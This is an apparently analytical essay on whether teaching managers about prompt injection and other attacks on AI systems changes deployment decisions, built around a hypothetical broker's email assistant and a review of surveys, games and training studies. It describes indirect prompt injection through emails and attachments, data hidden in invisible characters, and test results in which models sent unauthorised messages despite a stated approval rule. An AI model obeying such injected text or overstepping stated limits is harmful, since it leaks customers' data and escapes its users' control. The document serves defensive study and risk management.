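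Written instructions have some value too. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave models 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email combined a permitted request with one to send an unauthorised message to an outsider. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sent the message 65 per cent of the time, and 12 per cent of the time once the user had stated that such messages needed approval. For GPT-5.4 the rate fell from 34 per cent to zero. A product manager who writes down what an assistant must not do will prevent many accidents. But GPT-5.2 sometimes broke the rule even though no attacker was involved, so a written rule is a poor defence against a deliberate attack.

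A connector's owner still has work to do after launch. OpenAI warns that an update may let a read-only connector change data, and recommends keeping the new function switched off until the owner has reviewed it.

Compliance staff often approve a system because a person will review what it does. They need to know that this review can fail even when it is formally in place. McNamara, who was a nurse practitioner for 20 years, describes care teams accepting an AI system's recommendations so completely that the recommendation became the decision. He also cites a 2024 survey in which security teams ignored 62 per cent of their alerts, and analysts' accuracy fell by 40 per cent after long shifts. Claims handlers checking drafts do a different job, so these percentages don't apply to them, but fatigue probably affects their checking too.

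Even an alert reviewer can miss data hidden in a reply, because, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out, it can be stored in characters that do not appear on the screen. They also warn against letting messages to colleagues go out unreviewed, since a manipulated assistant could ask a colleague to approve something dangerous. Compliance staff should ask what the reviewer will see and how much time they will have. If a handler at the broker has 80 drafts a day and needs two minutes for each, the checking takes two hours and forty minutes. If nobody has set that time aside, compliance staff should stop counting the review as a protection and ask for a limit on which addresses the assistant can write to.

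The chief operating officer can manage with less technical knowledge than any of the others, but she has to understand what a percentage means. Someone who hears that a filter blocks 99 per cent of attacks may wrongly think the company has a 1 per cent chance of a breach. She should ask how many customers a single successful attack could affect, and who could stop it. If it could affect every customer and nobody could stop it, she can send the system back for narrower permissions, knowingly accept the risk or refuse it. David C says the people who own the risk should know that no product will remove it, and that if the business cannot tolerate what remains, the task may not suit a language model. She should ask the same question whenever a department requests wider access. OpenAI recommends that a company record the credible ways someone could abuse an agent before extending what it can reach.

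OpenAI wrote its advice for security leaders, and David C wrote his for security professionals. The case for applying their advice to procurement, compliance and executive staff rests on argument, as neither reports a trial in which non-specialists asked such questions and made better choices as a result.

### Leaving it to the specialists

Few managers know contract law, so companies employ lawyers. Managers could rely on security staff in the same way to understand attacks. McNamara wants security staff involved from the start, but says that this "does not mean every privacy professional needs to think like a threat hunter". In his view, a company needs some people who think that way and needs to include them in its discussions.

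The comparison with lawyers fails because someone who has never heard of prompt injection has no reason to ask the security team about it. A manager recognises a contract and knows to call a lawyer. The broker's head of claims saw a tool for answering email, and she had no sign that the security team should look at it.

Specialists can also misunderstand prompt injection. David C says that many security professionals with web application experience assume it resembles SQL injection. Willison complains that developers confuse it with tricking a chatbot into saying something embarrassing, and so dismiss it as somebody else's problem. Both are reporting their own experience rather than a survey. If they are right, a procurement officer who asks a specialist may still get a wrong answer, but is unlikely to do better alone after an hour's training.

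A company could rely less on managers noticing problems by automatically referring every system that reads outside text and opens customer records to the security team. The head of claims would then only have to answer a few factual questions on a form. This would be cheaper than training everybody, and probably more reliable. She would still have to realise that "outside text" includes an attachment or a repairer's website, and a manager would still have to weigh the security team's advice against slower replies to people with flooded homes.

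Procurement, product, compliance and executive staff don't need to be trained as security specialists, but each needs a short question to ask and enough understanding to recognise a bad answer.

### Leaving it to the suppliers

People who use websites never had to learn about SQL injection. David C recalls that the attacks peaked around 2010, when few sites had protected themselves, and that about a decade of breaches led to better defaults, so sites now rarely have the problem. Suppliers know far more about their products than buyers do, and one fix by a supplier protects every customer. Buyers benefited from the supplier's improvements between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 without having to learn anything.

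Unfortunately, the defaults that ended SQL injection relied on a way of separating commands from data, which language models lack. Suppliers also cannot foresee every combination of tools. Willison points out that they can fix their own products but can do nothing for customers who connect tools from several sources, such as one that reads private data and another that fetches web pages. OpenAI says that even when a provider runs the whole platform, the customer remains responsible for who may use an agent, what data it can reach, how much authority it has and when a person must approve its actions. OpenAI sells such platforms and so has an interest in not answering for its customers' settings, but a supplier cannot know which of the broker's files the claims team needs.

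The supplier could still have prevented the broker's problem by shipping the assistant with access to one file at a time. The product manager would presumably have kept that setting too, and the customer list would have been much safer even if nobody at the broker had learned about attacks. A safe default will protect a company that never changes its settings more than training will. Meta suggests a technical version of this, in which each tool is labelled with which of the three properties it has, so that software could block a dangerous combination or ask for approval.

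Companies do change settings. A restrictive default slows claims down, and during a week of storms the head of claims would ask someone to lift it. OpenAI warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push people towards less supervised tools, so refusing her outright is also risky. Whoever answers her request needs to know what the restriction was preventing.

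## Where is knowledge of attacks lost before a decision is made?

Whoever answers the head of claims may not know what the restriction was preventing, even if someone else at the company does. Knowledge of attacks can fail to affect a decision in four ways. Nobody in the organisation may have heard of the attack. Specialists may understand it while the people who choose and set up systems do not. A specialist may report a weakness, but managers who want to launch may resist. Or everyone may accept the report, but nobody is responsible for acting on it.

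The right remedy depends on where the knowledge is lost. A training course could help a company where nobody has heard of prompt injection, but not one whose director has read the test results and launched anyway. Most of the evidence comes from interviews with no more than a few dozen people. Interviews are a good way to learn how knowledge gets lost inside a company, but they can't show how often it happens.

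### Nobody knows

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed the developer in charge of building machine learning models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020). Five organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer about tools, 22 said they lacked the right ones to protect these systems. (Elsewhere the figure is 25 of 28, which apparently counts three government bodies that gave no clear answer.) The 28 organisations should have been better informed than most, because ten were cybersecurity firms and all had fairly mature machine learning work.

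Some of them thought protection was somebody else's job. Ten organisations rented machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. Many security analysts assumed the free toolkits published by companies like Google and Facebook could already withstand attacks, as they would expect of ordinary software from a large company. The broker's security staff similarly relied on the supplier's certificates.

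Developers at smaller companies had similar gaps. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, interviewed 15 people at European start-ups with fewer than 200 employees. Each participant drew the steps of a machine learning project and marked where an attacker might strike. Many switched from describing attacks on the model to describing stolen passwords and keys without noticing. One said that an attacker would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure to poison the training data, although poisoned data can also arrive in ordinary users' uploads.

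Nine of the 14 participants who described their background had a doctorate, and 12 had taken lectures or seminars on machine learning. Participants took ordinary security threats seriously, but four of the 15 regarded attacks on machine learning as the responsibility of somebody else, such as a client or another team, and about half doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability. One participant was unconcerned about poisoning because his company had not seen much of it, though the company may not have been looking for it.

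The doubters may have been right about the risk at the time. One participant had seen criminals use gaps in AI systems for partly automated fraud, but not systematic attacks of the kind researchers study. Bieringer and colleagues accept that the general lack of concern might mean harmful attacks were still rare.

Two other studies from those years also found low awareness but explained it differently. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarises both. Boenisch and colleagues (2021) studied 72 practitioners and concluded that awareness was low because companies put functionality ahead of security. Mink and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people and found that a key obstacle was a lack of exposure to attacks and the relevant tools. Their explanation suggests that teaching people would have helped, but if Boenisch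 and colleagues are right, people did not learn because their employers did not reward it.

This evidence is now partly out of date. Kumar and colleagues asked organisations to choose the most damaging attack from a list of eleven that did not include prompt injection. Most had built their own models with standard toolkits, so they had developers who might have learned about the attacks. A company like the broker, which buys a finished assistant, may have nobody in that position.

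### The knowledge stays with specialists

By 2026, some security staff knew about attacks on language models. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. All had used language models and worked in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for intruders. The interviewers asked about five risks, including invented facts, excessive reliance on the model and leaks of private data. They left out prompt injection and data poisoning because they wanted to discuss the consequences of using a model rather than ways of attacking it, but participants kept raising these attacks.

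The apparent large change since 2020, when one security analyst told Kumar and colleagues that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic", is uncertain because the two groups aren't comparable. Thurner and colleagues advertised a study about language models and turned away anyone without experience of them, so they probably attracted people with an unusual interest in the subject. Most of these specialists still said the exercises had helped them identify risks they had not considered before.

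Concern about attacks may also depend on a person's background. Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals and found that those who had studied or worked in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, but they found no such link for a background in machine learning. If that is true more widely, the people who build AI systems will often depend on security staff to warn them.

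A study of 12 people can't establish much, however. Kakkad and colleagues recruited some of them at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and the rest through a university's alumni network. Ten of the 12 had worked with machine learning, so any comparison with people who hadn't rests on two participants. If there were no real connection, a pattern as strong as the one for security work would still appear by chance 3.5 per cent of the time, and one as strong as that for machine learning work 5.6 per cent of the time. Researchers conventionally draw the line at 5 per cent, so the two results fall on opposite sides of it although they barely differ, and one changed answer might have reversed the finding.

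Even an education in security may not cover these attacks. Kakkad and colleagues also studied 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University, most of whom specialised in information security. Nearly all had taken part in capture-the-flag contests, in which people practise breaking into specially built systems. Nine had learned about attacks on websites that way, but only one had learned about attacks on machine learning.

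Neither Thurner and colleagues nor Kakkad and colleagues studied what happens to knowledge of attacks once it leaves the security team, so their work doesn't show how much of it reaches a product manager or a procurement officer. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, most of them at technology companies. One described a gap on the product side, saying that many people working on AI products don't know what to test, why they need to test or how to think about the risk. The comment was about harm from AI in general, and attacks are a less familiar part of that.

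Executives may be even further removed from knowledge of attacks. In a 2026 survey by Heimdal, a security software company, US executives were more confident than practitioners, by 29 per cent to 7 per cent. One explanation is that bad news gets lost or softened on its way up. But executives may also be confident because of contracts or insurance that analysts have never seen, and the figures are consistent with either explanation. Heimdal also has a commercial reason to publicise the gap.

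Specialists' knowledge of attacks can fail to reach decision-makers even when nobody hides it or overrules the specialists. At the broker, it stayed with the security staff because nobody asked them about the claims mailbox.

### The finding meets resistance

A company can resist a finding only if somebody has tested the system. According to IANS, 29 per cent of organisations had done adversarial testing, so about seven in ten had no such results of their own.

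*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what happens at the others. It draws on 17 interviews in China about the red teaming of generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or video). The participants included employees who tested their own company's systems, outsourced testers, university researchers, a product manager and an outside expert on a government project.

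Testing often came so late that its findings were unwelcome. Eleven participants said they joined after developers had built the software, and four said they tested just before the public release. By then, fixing a serious problem means rebuilding something the company has already paid for, and perhaps missing a launch date. The same problem would have been cheap to fix earlier. At the broker, a line in the requirements could have restricted the assistant to one claim file if somebody had suggested it before the purchase. Adding that restriction afterwards might mean asking the supplier to rewrite the connection to the customer database.

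The pressure on testers was sometimes open. An outsourced tester recalled that on the fifth day of one test, his boss hinted that the defenders should win because this would avoid a lot of trouble later. At other times he heard that the testers shouldn't be too harsh on the defending team, which was usually larger.

Another outsourced tester worked on a weather prediction system. His team got in through a back door and paused the sensors that supplied the AI with data. They also made it produce false reports of weather disasters, written to be entertaining, which managers at first thought might attract attention on social media. Later the managers were furious and ordered the team to stop. The tester said the weakness lay in the system's basic design and the defenders could not fix it. Ren and colleagues quote his story in pieces, so it is hard to tell which discovery angered the managers.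 Either way, they stopped the attacks after learning that outsiders could interfere with the system.

A company can also weaken a test through its choice of testers and the methods it lets them use. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Another team had only four part-time interns, who would have struggled to tell a director to postpone a launch. On a different project, a manager told testers to use their imagination and avoid published methods, reasoning that the engineers would already have fixed anything documented online. That is a poor assumption about prompt injection, which people have documented for years but nobody has completely fixed.

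Some companies did not want to find more than a regulator would. An engineer at an online retailer told Ren and colleagues that her company put shareholders first and expected regulators not to single it out. She said it would aim to be "the second least" compliant company in AI safety. She thought the safest company would give its customers a worse product.

Other organisations tested against fixed lists. The outside expert received four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet, and wrote prompts to see whether the system would reproduce them. At a social media company, four testers split a list of keywords and discussed only the words on it. A company that tests this way can truthfully say it has done red teaming, but the method would be nearly useless against attacks that adapt, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email attacks did.

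These accounts should be read with some caution. Much of the testing concerned harmful content, such as pornography or banned political terms, and Ren and colleagues included only people whose work dealt with harm to users. More than half the participants had less than a year of red-teaming experience. The paper gives some totals out of 15 participants and others out of 17, so it isn't clear what share the eleven late testers represent.

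The testers also gave their own side of the story. A boss who asked them to go easier may have thought a finding was trivial, or known that the team planned to replace the component. The only product manager in the study spoke about protecting schoolchildren, not about why a manager might reject a report. Some organisations behaved well. One company testing a therapy chatbot arranged for a counsellor to help any test user who showed signs of distress.

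The basic mechanism does not depend on the type of flaw. A flaw found late costs more to fix, and the person who reports it will be unpopular, whether it involves stolen files or offensive pictures. The 17 interviews can't show how often this happens to security findings, or how often it happens outside China.

### The finding is accepted but nobody must act

Suppose a tester had shown the broker's managers a hostile email that worked, and they had all agreed it was serious. Each of them could still have a sensible reason to wait. The product manager could expect the security team to deal with it, and the security team could expect the supplier to, since the supplier built the assistant. The chief operating officer might assume that somebody would tell her if she needed to act.

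Smith and colleagues found this pattern among product managers, especially at large companies with many specialised teams. One interviewee described so many teams and so much bureaucracy before a launch that he trusted his colleagues to have approved the tool already. Earlier researchers had called product managers "gatekeepers" because engineers and ethics specialists saw them as the people who decide. The product managers in Smith and colleagues' study saw themselves as "guardrails", who uphold standards that more senior people set. If engineers wait for the product manager and the product manager waits for the executives, a warning can pass from one to the next without anyone making a decision. The executives may also lack the technical knowledge to make one, as Verdantix said of chief executives.

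Product managers also had little incentive to act. One interviewee explained that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff", so delaying a launch for testing may delay a product manager's promotion. Smith and colleagues then surveyed 303 people in product management and related jobs, about half of them in the United States. Thirty-seven per cent said that a lack of incentives made it harder for them or their team to use generative AI responsibly.

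These people were more likely to take steps that needed less effort. Forty-seven per cent had considered data privacy and taken steps to protect it, which one person can do alone without slowing anything down. Only 14 per cent, or about 43 people, had done adversarial testing or red teaming, the lowest figure for the eight practices in the survey. That is about half of IANS's 29 per cent, but the two figures count different things. A company may have a specialist team that tests its products without involving the product manager. Smith and colleagues also included people in product marketing, who would have little reason to test a chatbot by attacking it.

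Respondents whose companies had a written policy on generative AI were much more likely to have done adversarial testing, with odds 14.4 times as high. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so Smith and colleagues exaggerate when they describe the difference as fourteenfold. If 5 per cent of people without a policy had done such testing, an odds ratio of 14.4 would mean that about 43 per cent of people with one had, which is nearly nine times the share.

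That is still a very large difference, but it doesn't show that writing a policy causes testing. A company that takes attacks seriously is likely to do both, and Smith and colleagues suggest that they may be part of a single strategy. Clear incentives were also associated with more adversarial testing, but they made no detectable difference to privacy precautions. That seems reasonable, since people don't need much encouragement to do something that takes little effort.

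The survey covers responsible AI, which includes fairness, transparency and accuracy as well as attacks. Google funded the research, and a large technology company circulated the invitation to the interviews. The answers are self-reported. Seventy-seven per cent of respondents said that it was unclear what responsibility looks like, while 27 per cent said they had experienced none of the listed difficulties. Those figures add up to 104 per cent, so either a few people ticked both or one of the figures is wrong.

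Smith and colleagues counted who had carried out tests but did not track what happened to the results. A company could have plenty of testers and still fail to repair the faults they report. The share of serious findings that it fixes within a set time would be a better measure of whether anybody has to act, though a low share could have other causes. The weather system's defenders could not repair the weakness, so a low rate there would have reflected a bad design as well as a lack of will.

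### Ignorance or incentives?

Much of this evidence suggests that ignorance is not the main problem. The online retailer had chosen to be second worst. The boss wanted the defenders to win because he understood what a bad result would mean. All 28 organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed said AI security mattered to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to protect machine learning from attack.

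Security specialists feel the same pressure. Thurner and colleagues' participants had serious concerns about language models but were strongly willing to adopt them, because competitors would do so and leave them little choice. One team had already built a model-based tool to read more than 300 emails that had got past its spam filters, knowing that such emails are untrusted input that a criminal can write.

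But a company that knows about an attack can still be right to go ahead. Participants in Thurner and colleagues' study disagreed about whether to let a model respond to incidents by itself. One analyst thought automated actions were too risky. Another argued that a slow response was more dangerous, and that if the model locked an account by mistake, an administrator could unlock it the next day. Both knew the risks and were arguing about whether somebody could undo the damage, a question that people without that knowledge would not think to ask. So knowledge of attacks may affect how a company uses a system even if competition means it will use one regardless.

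The product managers' answers suggest that ignorance is a bigger problem than incentives. Seventy-seven per cent complained about a lack of clarity and 39 per cent about a lack of training, against 37 per cent for incentives. But people may find it easier to tell a researcher that the rules are unclear than that they ignored a danger to get promoted. Also, a manager who would have to delay a launch if a test went badly has a reason not to order the test, and could then truthfully say in a survey that they knew of no problem.

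A calculation shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. Suppose that narrowing the permissions of the broker's assistant would cost the head of claims £40,000 in overtime. Suppose also that a theft of customer files would cost the company £2 million, that the true chance of a theft is 5 per cent a year, and that her department would bear a tenth of the loss. She has a financial reason to narrow the permissions if the loss she expects to bear is greater than the overtime cost. The table gives that expected loss for one year.

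| | She would bear a tenth of the loss | She would bear all of it |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks the chance is 0.1% | £200 | £2,000 |
| She knows the chance is 5% | £10,000 | £100,000 |

Only the last figure is above £40,000. If she learns the true risk, she will still leave the permissions wide, because most of the loss would fall on other people. If the company instead makes her responsible for the whole loss without teaching her the risk, she will also leave them wide, because she thinks a theft is very unlikely. A researcher who interviewed her before either change could correctly report that she lacked knowledge, incentives, or both.

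If a tenth of the loss falls on her budget, knowledge alone would be enough to make her act only when the chance of a theft is above 20 per cent a year, but that threshold drops to 2 per cent if she bears the whole loss. Knowledge of attacks should therefore make the most difference where the danger is very large or the precaution is cheap. It is more likely to sway a procurement officer who has to add one question to a form than a head of claims who has to find £40,000.

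Responsible AI offers a rough test of whether awareness improves practice, because awareness there rose over several years. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry. Studies from 2019 to 2022 often found that developers had not thought of fairness or transparency as relevant to their work, while later studies found wide awareness. Over the same period, many companies replaced improvised checks with regular ones. This fits the view that awareness helps, but laws, company policies and specialist jobs also spread in those years and could also explain the change.

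Deng and colleagues report that many people who recognised these values still lacked training and organisational support, or did not prioritise the values in their daily work. In regulated fields such as finance and health care, some organisations formally required fairness testing but rarely provided the support or skilled staff to do it. Rewards could help. Some companies considered good documentation when judging employees' performance, and people there kept it up although it was laborious.

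Only two of the 161 studies used controlled experiments, so this literature can't show what would have happened if a company had changed what people knew but not their rewards. A training course at the broker would make that kind of change, because the head of claims would better understand what a hostile email can do but the overtime would still come out of her budget.

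## Does knowing about attacks change deployment decisions?

It is uncertain whether a course on prompt injection would change what the head of claims decides. Research on similar questions suggests that teaching people about threats can change what an organisation does, at least when they can act on what they learn. It also suggests that years of security experience don't reliably lead to better decisions. Most of this research concerns ordinary computer systems, and most of its participants are engineers or security staff.

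The studies differ in how much they can prove. A survey can show that people who know about attacks work at better-protected organisations, but not whether the knowledge or the protection came first. A game allows a fairer comparison because people with different backgrounds face the same problem, but their decisions have no real consequences. Researchers who follow an organisation before and after a course can observe real decisions, though something else may have changed in the meantime. To isolate the effect of knowledge, they would have to teach a randomly chosen group of managers about attacks and compare their decisions with those of managers who weren't taught.

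### Surveys of people who build AI

For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 people who worked with machine learning which protections their organisations had for AI systems, from a list that included documentation, human review, incident response and security testing. Organisations had more protections where the participant had seen someone get round an AI system, where the participant expected an attack, and where the use of AI was more mature, meaning that models had moved from planning into production. If there were no real connection, links this strong would appear by chance 1.2, 1.3 and 0.4 per cent of the time, respectively. The size of the organisation made no detectable difference.

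Having seen an attack is a kind of awareness, but few of the incidents participants reported were attacks on machine learning. About 17 per cent of them had seen somebody get round a system, and only five people described something that Grosse and colleagues could identify as an attack on a model. Others described data breaches, or criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The link may only mean that organisations add protections after trouble of any kind.

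Forty of the 139 respondents had taken a lecture or intensive course on attacks on machine learning. They rated all five real attacks in the survey as more relevant to their work than the other 99 did. Grosse and colleagues also included an invented attack, which would supposedly delete a model before anyone had trained it. Both groups rated it low, and the small difference between them could easily be chance, so the people who had studied attacks were not simply more worried about everything.

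The evidence that their organisations were also better protected is weaker than it first appears. On average, organisations had 3.45 protections where the participant had taken such a course and 2.72 where the participant had not. The difference is less than one item, on a list that gives documentation the same weight as security testing. Grosse and colleagues report in their main text that a difference this large would arise by chance only 0.24 per cent of the time, but their appendix gives 5 per cent, the conventional limit. Recalculating from the group sizes and the test statistic also gives 5 per cent. The test statistic is 2403, so the 0.0024 in the main text may be a copying error.

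The course may not have caused even this difference. Grosse and colleagues suggest it is unclear whether knowledge or concern comes first, because worried people also go and learn more. An employer that takes security seriously may pay for both the course and the protections. Mature users of AI had more protections, and the comparison between people with and without a course did not control for maturity. People who have taken a course may also be better at recognising protections their employer already has.

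More protections don't always mean a better decision. In 14 answers, participants dismissed data poisoning because no outsider could reach their training data. A company that understands poisoning well enough to know that it isn't exposed can reasonably spend nothing on defending against it.

The survey includes very few people who make deployment decisions. About 90 of the 139 respondents were machine learning engineers, researchers or data scientists, while three were product owners and five were auditors. The form did not list procurement as a role. Nine other people looked at the questionnaire but declined to complete it because they felt they knew too little, had not come across the subject or thought it irrelevant to their field. The survey therefore missed some of the people who might gain most from a course.

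### Leaders who understand the risk

IANS asked 113 CISOs how well their senior leaders understood AI risk, but did not survey the leaders themselves. Among CISOs who were optimistic about managing that risk over the next 24 months, 80 per cent said senior leaders had a fair or good understanding of it, compared with 48 per cent of pessimists. The gap is probably too wide to be due to chance unless one of the groups was very small, and the press release does not give their sizes.

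IANS measured how confident the CISOs felt, not how secure their organisations were. The same person judged both the leaders and the future, so a CISO on good terms with the board might answer both questions positively. Optimists were also more likely to report clear ownership of AI governance (74 per cent against 40), control of the AI security budget (81 against 50) and a security team that used AI effectively (70 against 38). These gaps and the one for leaders' understanding are all between 31 and 34 points, so leaders' understanding did not stand out. A well-run company probably has all four advantages, and the figures can't show which of them produces the confidence.

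The CISOs' ratings of present risk varied with the maturity of their AI security programmes. Those with mature programmes rated it 3.7 out of 10 on average, and those with immature ones rated it 7.8. IANS found that feelings about present risk had little bearing on confidence about the future. Hope about the next two years was instead associated with leaders' understanding.

One result in the press release cannot be right as printed. It reports understaffed security teams for 9 per cent of pessimists and 41 per cent of optimists, yet it associates good staffing with optimism. It also gives the gap as 38 points, although the difference is 32. Okoone's *Better AI security today does not guarantee confidence about tomorrow*, a blog post from a technology services firm, gives the same percentages for *fully* staffed teams. That would resolve the contradiction about staffing, but it may be the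 blogger's own correction.

Organisations can know about AI risks without testing for them. According to IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence*, 66 per cent of organisations had a dedicated AI policy, but only 29 per cent had tested their AI systems. If the same organisations answered both questions, at least 37 per cent had a policy but had done no testing. The report also found that 74 per cent of AI environments drew data from outside sources, which exposes them to indirect prompt injection. CISOs presumably know what security testing is for, so at many of the organisations that had not tested, the security team's knowledge had not led to a test.

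### Experts, managers and a Lego power station

Researchers have used a board game called Decisions & Disruptions to compare how different people make security decisions. A team protects a small hydroelectric company. In each of four rounds, the team has $100,000 to spend on protections such as firewalls, staff training and security cameras, and a game master then tells the players which attacks got through. Players can also spend $20,000 on a threat assessment, which describes who threatens the company, how they attack and what the effects could be.

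Frey, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, watched 43 people play in 12 teams: four of security experts, four of non-technical managers and four of computer scientists. The experts liked advanced technology and tended to neglect gathering information about threats, and some of their teams did badly. Managers also favoured technology and paid less attention than the others to staff. The computer scientists spread their money more evenly and got the best results. Technical teams reasoned from concrete scenarios and past incidents, while the others relied more on intuition. The experts were more confident than the rest, even when their choices turned out badly. Frey and colleagues warn against generalising from so few teams.

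A larger study, *The best laid plans or lack thereof* (Shreeve, Hallett and colleagues, 2021), analysed 208 games that a national public organisation ran over 16 months with 948 players. The players included 260 security specialists, 122 risk specialists, 67 managers, 65 board-level executives and 20 people from legal work. About 29 per cent of teams went bust. No group was significantly better at avoiding going bust or at limiting its losses, and teams with mixed backgrounds did no better than teams whose members shared a background.

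Of the 208 teams, 200 bought the threat assessment, usually in the first or second round, but they did not necessarily use it. Shreeve and colleagues transcribed the discussions of eight teams of security experts and found that players disregarded threat information the game had given them. Only one of the eight teams analysed threats systematically. The players also preferred buying new products to repairing what the company already had. All 208 teams bought a firewall for the power station, but 60 never upgraded the company's PCs. The game contains no AI, but a company would be making a similar choice if it bought a prompt injection filter for its email assistant and left the assistant's permissions broad.

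These games don't show that threat awareness is useless, because both studies compared people by background and offered every team the same information. Only eight teams went without the threat assessment, too few for a useful comparison with the teams that had it.

The finding that no group did better is also weaker than it sounds. Eighty of the teams included a security specialist and 128 did not. A rough calculation suggests that the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 15 percentage points or more in the share of teams going bust. Specialists could have cut that share by a third, from 29 per cent to about 19, and the study would probably have missed it. The rules of the game also narrow the differences between teams. Four rounds provide $400,000 and all the protections together cost $500,000, so most teams finish with much the same protections and differ mainly in the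 order they bought them.

### Practising the decision

Jalali (2017), in *Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development*, used a computer simulation in which players ran a company's security for five simulated years, choosing how much of the IT budget to spend on preventing, detecting and recovering from attacks. Spending reduced profit immediately but took time to have any effect, so players who waited for the first attack spent too late. Jalali recruited 38 professionals at a cybersecurity conference, with an average of 15 years' experience in IT and security, and 29 master's students with none. Everyone had ten minutes to play as often as they liked against five attacks at fixed times, then ten more minutes against attacks at random times.

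The two groups' best results did not differ significantly at either level. The comparison slightly favours the students, who had more chances of a good score because they played a median of 12 runs at each level, against about nine for the professionals. Even so, 15 years of experience gave the professionals no obvious advantage. Both groups received the same short briefing, so the study tested general experience, not knowledge of particular attacks.

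Jalali concludes that the professionals learned through practice, because those who played more runs had higher best scores. The correlations were 0.35 and 0.32 at the two levels (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The students' correlations were slightly higher, at 0.39 and 0.34, although Jalali did not count them as significant in that smaller group. But a player's best score tends to rise with the number of runs even if the player learns nothing, because each run is another chance at a high score. Practice may well help, but these correlations don't establish that it does.

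The six professionals who improved fastest against the fixed attacks fell an average of 56 per cent in the rankings when the attacks became unpredictable. Some of that fall was probably due to luck in their earlier results. They may also have learned the pattern of the fixed attacks, which did not help them against different ones. A manager whose course covered only last year's attacks on AI systems could have the same problem.

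### Two hours of training in New York

In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught employees of New York City Cyber Command about threats in 2017 and then followed what the organisation did. Cyber Command defends the city government's computer systems. Twenty-five employees, 37 per cent of the staff, took a one-hour class and then had a one-hour individual session to apply the method to their own jobs.

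The method starts with the employee's goal and the systems that support it. The employee identifies the one system the others depend on and works out what could stop it from working. They then ask who could exploit each weakness and what that attacker would need, and finally plan defences. The broker's product manager would have had to ask similar questions about the claims assistant.

The 25 participants proposed 147 protective measures. They judged a third of these to be new to the organisation and nearly a third to be improvements on existing ones. Thirty days later, 21 participants had carried out at least one of their measures. Six had turned a meeting-room wall into a board of urgent priorities, and their leaders later made it a formal way of tracking the work.

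Stevens and colleagues checked the organisation's records after 120 days. It had added a second login check to 80 accounts, which stopped attackers from taking over five accounts with special privileges. It had also put 1,331 new sensors on unmonitored machines, and these identified 541 attempted intrusions. In a 24-hour trial, outside researchers found three previously unknown weaknesses in a public web server, and the organisation then repaired them.

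The exercise led one participant, an administrative employee with no technical role, to see the danger in a wiki and a shared drive with wide-open permissions. Something very similar happened at the broker. Stevens and colleagues also found no sign that people in technical jobs applied the method more accurately than others, though 25 participants are too few to rule out a difference.

The study had no control group, so some of these measures might have happened anyway. The participants were volunteers, and their leaders had promoted the project and helped to judge the results. The number of intrusions recorded depends on where the sensors were, and the sensors would have recorded the same attempts whatever the city's reason for installing them. Many of the measures were standard advice, so the training may have given staff an opportunity to press for things that some of them already knew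 were missing. Stevens and colleagues note that the organisation had not taken these measures even though it complied with the official standards, which suggests that the opportunity was useful.

It is less certain that the broker would see the same result. Eighteen of the 25 participants were technicians, and protecting the city was their job. Making the system more secure took them some effort, but it did not slow their own department's service to the public or use up its overtime budget. Their leaders wanted the results and put them into practice. Even so, five people did not adopt the method in their daily work, four because they were too busy and one because they wanted more training. The head of claims would be just as short of time and would have a much stronger reason to leave the settings alone.

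### A trial that would answer the question

The table lists the studies in order, starting with the strongest evidence about whether knowledge changes decisions.

| Study | Who took part | What the researchers did | Systems | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevens and colleagues | 25 staff of a city's cyber defence body | Taught all of them and compared before with after | Ordinary IT | Protections adopted, attacks stopped |
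| Jalali | 38 professionals, 29 students | Compared people with and without experience | Simulated company | Profit |
| Shreeve and colleagues | 948 players in 208 teams | Compared backgrounds | Board game | Teams going bust, losses |
| Frey and colleagues | 43 players in 12 teams | Compared backgrounds | Board game | Choices and reasoning |
| Grosse and colleagues | 139 AI practitioners | Compared people who had and had not taken a course | Real AI systems | Protections reported |
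| IANS | 113 CISOs | Compared optimists with pessimists | Real AI systems | Confidence |

Stevens and colleagues taught people about threats to ordinary systems, while Grosse and colleagues and IANS asked people about AI without teaching them. A trial could teach people about attacks on AI. It would recruit procurement officers, product managers, compliance staff and executives who are about to choose or approve an AI system. A random half would spend an hour learning how people attack such systems, what an attacker needs and how much an attack could cost. The others would spend the hour on another AI subject, such as accuracy, so that any difference between the groups could not come merely from thinking about AI.

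The researchers would then record the settings each person chose. For an assistant like the broker's, the most useful figure would be how many customer files a single successful email could expose. They could also test the finished systems by sending them hostile emails, with permission, and measuring how much information leaked. They should include at least one harmless system, such as an assistant that reads only public documents and cannot send anything. If managers who had taken the course restricted that system too, the course would have made them more nervous without teaching them which systems are dangerous. Grosse and colleagues used their invented attack for a similar purpose.

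The number of participants depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose that a share *p₁* of untaught managers chooses narrow permissions, and that the course raises this to *p₂*. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

people. The constant comes from those two percentages.

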